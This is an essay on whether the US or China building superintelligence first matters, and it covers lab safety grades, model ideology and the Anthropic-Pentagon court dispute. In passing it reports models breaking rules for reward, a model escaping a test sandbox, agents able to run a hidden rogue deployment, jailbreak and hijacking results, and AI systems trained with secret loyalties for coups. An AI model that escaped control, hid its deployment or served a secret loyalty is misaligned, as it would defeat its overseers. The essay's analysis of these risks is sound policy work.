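Laboratories have trouble keeping their models inside the limits they set. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that models have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them in order to earn a reward, as well as OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a hacking incident. The problem extends beyond American laboratories. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment through a configuration flaw, without causing direct harm. That incident may reflect the testers' precautions as much as the model's behavior.

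In the first half of 2026, the research organisation METR had unusual access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. Such a deployment would be far from a takeover, but the finding means that loss of control is not a concern only for much later systems. All four companies are American, so the finding doesn't show whether Chinese companies would do better or worse.

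Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, tests models from around the world. According to a headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, its results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control "stagnates". Laboratories seem to be making more progress on getting models to refuse people who would misuse them than on the harder problem of making the models themselves trustworthy.

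### Which country's laboratories are more careful

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories' safety practices are worse than American ones. It says that as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that Tegmark co-founded, published a broader comparison, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven outside experts, including the Chinese AI scientist Yi Zeng, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

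| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
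| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the national averages, and xAI scores below two of the three Chinese companies. Someone who wants a careful builder to win therefore needs to know which American company would be first. No company scores well in the last column, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

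The grades also partly reward openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they rest largely on public information and a survey, and that the four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey. A company that took careful precautions in secret would score badly. But Z.ai did answer and still got a D-. The reviewers thought even this grade largely reflected Chinese regulation, because the company had published no safety framework of its own.

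Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies disclose. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, which used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures for the same round of tests, with rates of 95 to 100 per cent for three DeepSeek models and 5 to 12 per cent for four American ones. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the AI reads while working for someone else.

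Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. It resisted CAISI's own automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones. However, it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it helped with offensive hacking without objection.

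CAISI's method puts Chinese models at a disadvantage. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its service. CAISI acknowledges that testing through Z.ai's service might have given different results. The comparison is still a fair measure of what criminals can get, since they can download the model too, but it is a less fair measure of how much effort Z.ai puts into preventing misuse.

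A more basic problem is that these tests mostly measure misuse rather than loss of control. A model that helps a criminal write malicious software is still obeying a human. If a prompt can easily undo a developer's safety training, that reflects badly on the developer's skill, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the developer could control a superintelligence. Tests of honesty are more relevant, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents Concordia AI's results for 15 developers in 2025, reports that only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on honesty and that 30 per cent scored below 50. On safeguards, only the Claude and GPT families were consistently above 80. Concordia has no obvious reason to favour American companies, so this is some of the best evidence that the leading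 two are ahead.

Amodei's other condition, that developers hold a model back when something looks wrong, is harder to compare. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their best hacking models for longer, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that organisations have to register to use them. In October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had also curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence.

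The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies' present caution may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave in the last months of a close race.

The best American laboratories seem more careful and more skilful than the Chinese ones, which is a reason to prefer that an American laboratory builds superintelligence first, if somebody must. But the difference is too small to make anyone confident that an American laboratory would stay in control of what it built.

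### Would the Communist Party pull the plug?

A laboratory's carelessness might matter less if its government were quick to intervene. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, that the Chinese Communist Party fears someone, abroad or even inside the Party, will use AI to undermine its rule. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whom Shih expected to be in charge of AGI, had said at Davos that China should not go all out on AI without also developing brakes. Shih expected the Party to place people in government agencies and companies who could stop an AI, and was "all but certain" that DeepSeek already had someone who could "pull the plug".

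If Shih is right, the Party's desire to keep power could protect the rest of the world too. An AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, and Shih describes a leadership that would accept slower growth, and even deaths, to avoid losing power. Such a government might stop a dangerous project that a democracy would let a private company continue.

Chinese policy documents offer some support. A national AI safety framework from 2025 aims for AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and controllable", according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the framework discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version did. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control. But *AI Safety in China #24* describes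 a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The Carnegie Endowment also thought that China still had to create a highly effective system for evaluating models, so the Party may be able to slow or stop AI development without being able to judge well when it should.

Shih also says that Xi wants to win the technological competition with the United States, and that officials who are slow to carry out his policies risk being purged. An engineer or local official who suspected that a prized model was deceiving its makers would need courage to report it. At an American company, whistleblowers and a free press could expose the problem, although they couldn't shut the model down themselves.

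The American government can also stop a private laboratory, as one-party states can. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, the Future of Life Institute reports. The department cited national security and used export-control powers, so the order is not evidence that Washington would recognise a model that was escaping control.

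Shutting down a model is also harder once a company has released its weights. Beijing can order Moonshot to switch off its own computers, but it can't recall the copies of Kimi that people have downloaded in other countries. If Chinese companies released the weights of a dangerous model before anyone understood what it could do, the Party would be too late to stop its spread.

Keeping control then depends on noticing the danger while the model is still inside the laboratory. When asked what would make officials act, Shih gave the example of an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could remove it. Chinese officials are good at spotting that kind of disobedience, but an AI that was hiding its goals would presumably avoid it.

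## Whether it matters which state is in control

Even if the first state to build a superintelligence keeps control of it, the argument for racing holds only if the world would be much worse off with another state in control. Many Americans take this for granted when the other state is China. They may be right, but working out what would be worse, for whom, and for how long takes some care.

### Changing only the flag

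In one hypothetical case, a superintelligence obeys the American government, is two years ahead of any other AI, and controls enough drones and missile defences to impose that government's will on any country. How much it matters which state wins depends on how differently the future would go if the superintelligence obeyed the Chinese government instead and everything else were the same.

The test excludes some popular reasons for preferring an American victory. It assumes that both governments fully control their AI, so it sets aside the possibility that American laboratories may be more careful. A close race might tempt both sides to skip precautions, and a Chinese lead would probably be shorter than an American one because China is behind now. That is a reason to prefer long leads, and it would favour China if China were ahead. The test also rules out the unfair comparison of a China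 that has a superintelligence with the United States as it is today.

Considering a third state, Taiwan, helps to show what people are worried about. Taiwan shares a language and much of its culture with mainland China, but it holds free elections. Someone who would be alarmed if Beijing built transformative AI first, but relaxed if Taipei did, objects to the Communist Party's rule rather than to Chinese culture.

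Americans and Chinese people also have a selfish reason to want their own country to win. The moral question is easier to consider from the position of a Brazilian or a Kenyan, who has no say in either government.

A winner could pass on its rulers, its institutions, or the values it has trained into its AI models. Each of these can change without the others. For example, American voters can replace a president and keep the constitution, and a company can retrain a model while the government stays the same.

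### Repression without people to carry it out

Anthropic holds that a good outcome depends partly on where the best AI is first built. It fears a Chinese victory because dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch the population and punish dissent, and powerful AI could do this work instead. A government could then control far more people with far fewer police.

Surveillance by people takes a lot of labor. In 1989 about one East German in 60 either worked for the Stasi, the secret police, or informed for it. Human enforcers can also refuse orders that obedient robots would carry out. That same year General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Party imprisoned him and sent the troops in anyway, so a single refusal achieved little. But when soldiers in Moscow would not attack the Russian parliament in August 1991,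 the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within three days.

Anthropic's evidence comes from Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Security agencies there used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, which Anthropic thinks allowed more repression than people could have managed alone. This is strong evidence that the Party would use better AI for repression, because it already uses the AI it has. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace the enforcers, because the campaign also took many thousands of police officers and camp guards, as well as officials who stayed in Uyghur homes.

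In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robot police, nearly perfect lie detection, AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty, and an army that obeys a single leader. No dictatorship has been permanent so far, but he thinks superintelligence could remove "basically all historical threats" to a dictator's rule.

This would be a case of lock-in, where one set of rulers or values becomes very hard to replace. Dictatorships have ended because soldiers mutinied, crowds grew too large, foreign armies invaded, or the dictator died and the successors quarrelled. Robot soldiers would remove the threat from mutinies and crowds, and a decisive lead over other countries would remove the threat of invasion. Death is harder to avoid, but a ruler could order the AI to keep enforcing the same policies afterwards or to install a chosen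 successor.

A regime can be locked in without being perfectly secure. A government with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, the average would be 1,000 years. Someone unsure how badly the Party would rule might therefore still care a great deal about whether it wins, because if it ruled badly, nobody could correct that later.

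### Would an American winner stay democratic?

The argument about enforcers applies to any government. American presidents also depend on soldiers who may refuse illegal orders, officials who may resign, and police who carry out court rulings. If AI makes these people unnecessary in China, it does so in the United States too. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he writes that anyone would find it hard to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". He puts his hope in the American founders' system of divided government, but they designed it for a state that needed people's cooperation.

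An American leader who wanted permanent power would have to overcome courts, state governments, an opposition party and a free press. China's leader has no such opponents, and the legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. So an American victory is less likely to end in dictatorship, but how much less depends on who inside the government or the companies would give the AI its orders.

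Suppose an American victory had a 30 per cent chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship and a Chinese victory had a 90 per cent chance. Which state won would then be extremely important. If the figures were 70 and 90 per cent, it would matter a third as much, and there would be more to gain by preventing either state from acquiring that kind of power.

Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, is hostile to the Chinese government but raises a related doubt. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) argues that American AI may already be eroding American values through fake videos, targeted political manipulation and the spread of extreme content. It also notes that American companies were indispensable in building China's surveillance system. An American victory would therefore not automatically protect democracy, even if no American leader tried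 to abolish it.

### How the winner would treat everyone else

Repression at home mainly harms the winner's own citizens. To show that people elsewhere should fear a Chinese victory, one also has to show that China would treat them worse than the United States would.

How a state treats its citizens is an unreliable guide to how it treats foreigners. Britain and France were democracies while they ruled empires whose inhabitants mostly could not vote for the British or French parliament, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. China imprisons its dissidents but has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. A decisive advantage might end this restraint, because American power has been one of the reasons for it. China claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer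 anyone, which counts in its favour, although it had few bombs at the time.

Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might "behave responsibly on the international stage" even with superintelligence, but he argues that the history of similar dictatorships makes this a bad bet. Anthropic adds that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, compares Anthropic's certainty about China to religious faith. There is plenty of evidence about Xinjiang, so the criticism is too harsh on that point. It is fairer when applied to the claim that a Chinese lead would spread repression around the world, since selling cameras to governments that want them is very different from forcing a system of government on countries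 that don't want it.

Chinese officials present the United States as the country that wants to dominate. In June 2026 the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said major countries should not own AI (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). In September, after Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security, the ministry's Guo Jiakun complained of "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that people now associate Anthropic with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". It cited a Chinese ministry's warning that Anthropic's programming tool could send users' locations and identities abroad without their consent.

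One would expect some of this from the country that is behind, because a government can easily oppose domination when it is in no position to dominate.

Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argues that the winner might determine the world's "underlying operational logic". In a September 2025 article, which the newsletter Sinification translated as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping writes that whoever masters AI first may write the rules of the digital economy, and that economic power will then change the political order and eventually people's values. Huang Ping expects the United States to use its control of chips and models as a "colonial" tool to make other countries follow its rules. Huang Ping adds that the outcome may also settle whether the world follows the "hegemonic way", in which might makes right, or the "kingly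 way", a Confucian idea of virtuous and inclusive rule, and thinks China and the United States are likely to choose differently.

This is close to Anthropic's argument with the countries reversed. Both sides think the winner will set the rules and that their own side would set them more generously. Huang Ping asserts that China has no intention of remaking the world order but gives no evidence, and someone in a third country, such as Kenya, would have as much reason to ask Beijing for evidence as to ask Washington. But Huang Ping's practical advice is milder than Aschenbrenner's. Huang Ping recommends that China aim to stay roughly level with the United States without trying to crush it, which would leave neither country able to impose its values on the other.

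### Might a secure ruler become gentler?

Governments often repress people because they are afraid of losing power. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from critics, and might let people say what they liked as long as they did not take up arms. The ruler could also afford to be generous. If AI made everyone rich, the average person might live comfortably whichever state was in control.

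There is little historical evidence that security makes rulers gentler. Mao Zedong had no serious rival in 1958, when he launched the Great Leap Forward, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Taiwan's government lifted martial law in 1987, while it faced a growing opposition and American pressure to reform. Superintelligence would free a ruler from that sort of pressure. Even if a secure ruler allowed more freedom, that freedom would depend on the ruler's continuing goodwill, and people's criticism might change nothing.

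How much it matters which state is in control depends on what people want from the future. If they mainly want everyone to be safe, healthy and well fed, a competent dictatorship might provide most of that, and the choice of state would matter moderately. It would matter much more to people who think that present values contain serious errors nobody has noticed. Most governments tolerated slavery in 1750, and one that had made its values permanent then would still have slaves, however rich it had become. People who want such errors to come to light have a strong reason to prefer a state where critics can win an argument and then change the law.

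### What the models have learned

A winner's values might also spread through its products. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often exchanges views with Chinese officials, argued this in an April 2025 speech, which Sinification translated as *China's AI Moment*. Di expects the country with the leading models to gain "ideological dominance over the twenty-first century" because people ask language models what is good and bad. Chinese rules already require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe politically important people in six languages and concluded that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview. More recent studies have found that this is true of some subjects but hardly of others.

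Chinese and American models differ most on subjects that the Chinese government censors. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the others at most 2.8 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that censorship explains much of it, though Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove this.

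The language of a question affects the political opinions a model expresses about as much as the model's country of origin does. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues. Each model received 36,000 requests, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows the percentage of responses that were mostly or entirely negative about the issue.

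| Model | Origin | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 10.5 | 8.1 | 33.4 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.3 | United States | 17.8 | 16.3 | 39.7 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 19.2 | 30.2 | 34.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-3 | China | 19.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 10.8 |

In English, DeepSeek was about as negative on Chinese issues as GPT-4o-mini. In Chinese, all four models became less negative on Chinese issues, and the two Chinese models became much more negative on American ones. The issues about China came from American news and those about the United States from Chinese news, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing the two countries. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 1,200 questions.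 DeepSeek-R1 gave the most propaganda in simplified Chinese (used on the mainland), less in traditional Chinese, and almost none in English.

Chinese and American models differ even less in their answers to moral questions. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral values that thousands of people in both countries had also taken. They scored how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's, with 1 for a perfect match. Every model answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On the one survey where the models' origin made a difference, the average score was higher with Americans than with Chinese people by about 0.315 for American models and about 0.285 for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

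The most relevant study for a race is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which tested whom models will help to gain power. It asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with tasks such as taking a licence away from a competitor, and varied the nationalities of the person asking and the person who would lose power. It found no sign that either country's models were readier to help users from their own country. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. The models were also more reluctant when more people would lose power, refusing 14 per cent of requests to take it from an individual and 41 per cent of requests to take it from a whole society.

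Even so, models can favor some governments over others. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate identical policies and varied which government supported them. Three American models gave lower ratings to policies with Chinese or Russian support, while DeepSeek was the main exception. A model's preferences can also differ from its own government's. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices on divisive United Nations resolutions with American votes and found a large and consistent gap.

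A Chinese superintelligence would not necessarily have American values. Haslett and colleagues suspect that Chinese models resemble Americans because developers train them on mostly English text, with methods invented in the United States, and perhaps on the answers of American models. A Chinese government with a long lead could do without all three. It could also deliberately change a model's politics. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites evidence that much geopolitical bias comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves.

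Researchers can find some of these leanings inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal workings of a Chinese model, Qwen3-8B, with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen contained patterns linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Llama contained a pattern linked to American exceptionalism. Strengthening the pattern in Llama made it assert American superiority. If developers can adjust a model's politics this easily, its present answers are weak evidence of how a government would use a later model.

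The values a winner trains into its AI may also be the least durable part of its influence, as long as other governments keep their independence. Drexel gives the example of the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control, but on which China built the world's most sophisticated censorship system. A country that uses a foreign model can often retrain it or add its own filters, unless the winner controls the country's computers, in which case the country has already lost its independence.

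### Would reflection bring the winners together?

A more radical view is that it would matter little in the long run which state won, because any winner would reach much the same conclusions. A government with a superintelligence would have plenty of time and an excellent adviser. Political disagreements often rest on fear or factual mistakes, and such a government could correct the mistakes and would have little left to fear. In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit defended the underlying idea that people who knew the relevant facts and reflected carefully, without distorting influences, would have similar moral beliefs.

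American and Chinese people may already be more alike than their governments are. On one of the two surveys that Haslett and colleagues used, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But a survey of ordinary citizens provides little evidence about the few leaders who would control a Chinese superintelligence, or about what they would think after years of reflection.

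Even if Parfit was right about ideal reflection, a government might never reflect in that way. A ruler may see no reason to question an official doctrine, and an AI the ruler has trained to uphold it would be a poor critic. American leaders could also surround themselves with AI that agrees with them.

Better information probably wouldn't remove every disagreement either. Someone who cares only about one nation's greatness need not be wrong about any fact, and reflection might make that person a more consistent nationalist. Even a ruler who became convinced that everyone's interests count equally might not want to give up power. Most governments came to condemn slavery partly because abolitionists persuaded people, but also because of slave revolts, a civil war in the United States and pressure from the British navy. A winner that nobody could resist would face no such pressure to act on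 its conclusions.

Convergence would also have to happen before lock-in. A government might order its AI in the first year to protect the official doctrine against every later challenge, including from its own leaders. If those leaders began to doubt the doctrine in the tenth year, the AI would still follow the earlier order.

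## Who inside the winning state would decide

Whether America or China wins, particular people would give the AI systems their instructions, and most of the winning country's citizens would not be among those people.

Suppose the United States builds a superintelligence first, keeps control of it and is far enough ahead to impose its will on any other state. The system takes instructions from ten people: the president, four officials, three executives of the company that built it and two of its engineers. The other roughly 340 million Americans have no direct say in what the system does, even though most people would say that America had won. They are in much the same position as people in other countries, except that the ten may care more about Americans.

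If ten people control the winning system, whether a voter in Iowa has gained anything lasting depends on whether Americans can replace them. If the system obeys whoever lawfully holds certain offices, voters who dislike its instructions can elect a different president, who will then command it. If it obeys ten named people, an election changes nothing unless they agree to give up their access, and they could order the system to stop anyone who tried to remove them. Americans might not find out which arrangement they have until one of the ten loses an election.

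If China won, who held power would likewise depend on whom the system obeyed. If it obeyed all seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, they could still choose a new leader, but if it obeyed Xi Jinping personally, the other six would be almost as powerless as everyone else.

### Taking power without accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to go along with it, and the Moscow coup of 1991 collapsed because some of them wouldn't. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need, so that a tiny group or even one person could take over an established democracy. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

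- Open loyalty. A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He can present each step as modernisation.
- Secret loyalty. The leaders of an AI project train systems that seem to obey the customer but really obey them. A military robot might pass every security test and then join a coup after the army had deployed it.
- Exclusive access. A few people in a laboratory or a government have far better AI than anyone else. They use it for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they are strong enough to take the rest.

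Racing tends to lead to exclusive access, since a leader has reason to keep its best research model to itself. The secrecy that protects a country's lead over its rivals also gives the few citizens with access a lead over the rest of the country. With research at ten times the old pace, as in the earlier example, six months of secrecy would put a laboratory's managers five years ahead of Congress, the courts and the press.

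Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to write and enforce rules against helping with coups, to audit their models for secret loyalties, and to share their best systems with several groups so that nobody has the only copy. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly proposes that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

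One objection is that an army of loyal robots would take years to build, and until then a coup would still need human soldiers. That would delay the danger, but probably not until the whole army was automated, because a few hundred well-placed soldiers have sometimes been enough to overthrow a government.

The plotters also need AI that is loyal to them, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. One contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI with the job and couldn't easily have humans watching it. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would endanger everybody by adding to the risk of losing control of AI.

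Training an AI to refuse unlawful orders is an imperfect safeguard, because the AI has to know which orders are unlawful, and after a disputed election two people might both claim to be commander-in-chief. Rulers can also escape democratic control by formally legal means. In March 1933, Germany's parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. The vote reached the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, after the government had locked up many of the opposing deputies. An AI that checked only the vote count would have obeyed him. An AI with a stricter rule, against helping anyone escape elections and courts, would have refused, but it would have to judge constitutional questions, and its judgement would come from the company that trained it.

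Present models have some reluctance of this kind, but in the PowerBench tests they still complied with more than half of the requests to take power from a whole society. A plotter inside the laboratory could also train the reluctance out.

### Companies that rival states

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He ranks democracies second even though he wants them to be ahead. He thinks they need AI to defend themselves but must not turn it on their own people, and he worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", as The Decoder reported.

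Amodei runs an AI company, so he may have an interest in ranking companies low, but the reason he gives is that they have the data centres and the expertise but not a state's legitimacy or infrastructure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that if an AI is capable of taking over, whoever controls it can take over too. If so, who has the best model matters more than who has an army now, and companies should rank higher.

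Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the laboratories already rival states in some respects. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he notes that the American government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in 2025, while private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024. Companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker country off from their models in a dispute over taxes. He thinks superintelligence could let them launch cyberattacks, sway politics or invent new weapons "to seize power".

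A company still has obvious weaknesses. Its data centres are in known locations and need electricity, the police can arrest its executives, and the Commerce Department needed only its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. But the government can exploit these weaknesses only if it knows there is something to stop, and Segal points out that the laboratories understand their technology better than the regulators do. A company's best opportunity would therefore come in the weeks or months after a breakthrough it had kept secret.

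Even a company with no wish to rule could decide a great deal. Its staff will choose what the system refuses to do, whose instructions take priority and what happens when two officials disagree, unless the government makes those choices.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly over this question. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

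In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, where mistakes could be very grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

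The Pentagon's wish to move fast was part of the background to the dispute. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 required every AI contract to include the "any lawful use" wording. The strategy also stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to the essay *When the Court Said Orwellian*.

On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

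Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. It had never before applied that designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

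The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed about the result.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | That of an "adversary" | That of "any person" |
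| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, held that the law at issue deals with covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". About a month later, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos.

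The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception, not honest restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's demands.

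On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

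### Who controls a military AI in a democracy

The two courts also disagreed about who controls Claude once the military has it. The Pentagon said that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. Lin found that Anthropic can't change the deployed model, switch it off or see the military's prompts. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic might never have known if the Pentagon had broken them. The D.C. Circuit replied that the military can't use the same version forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

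Both courts are partly right, because the company has most of the control before delivery and the military has most of it afterwards. The limits a company trains into a model are therefore stronger than those it writes into a contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A company that wanted to stop a future president from misusing a superintelligence would have to do it in training, and so would a company that wanted to keep control of the system for itself. The military tests each new model before using it, but those tests might miss a secret loyalty.

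A serious democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the president and can remove him, but didn't choose Anthropic's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical technology should keep control over lawful military uses of it. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

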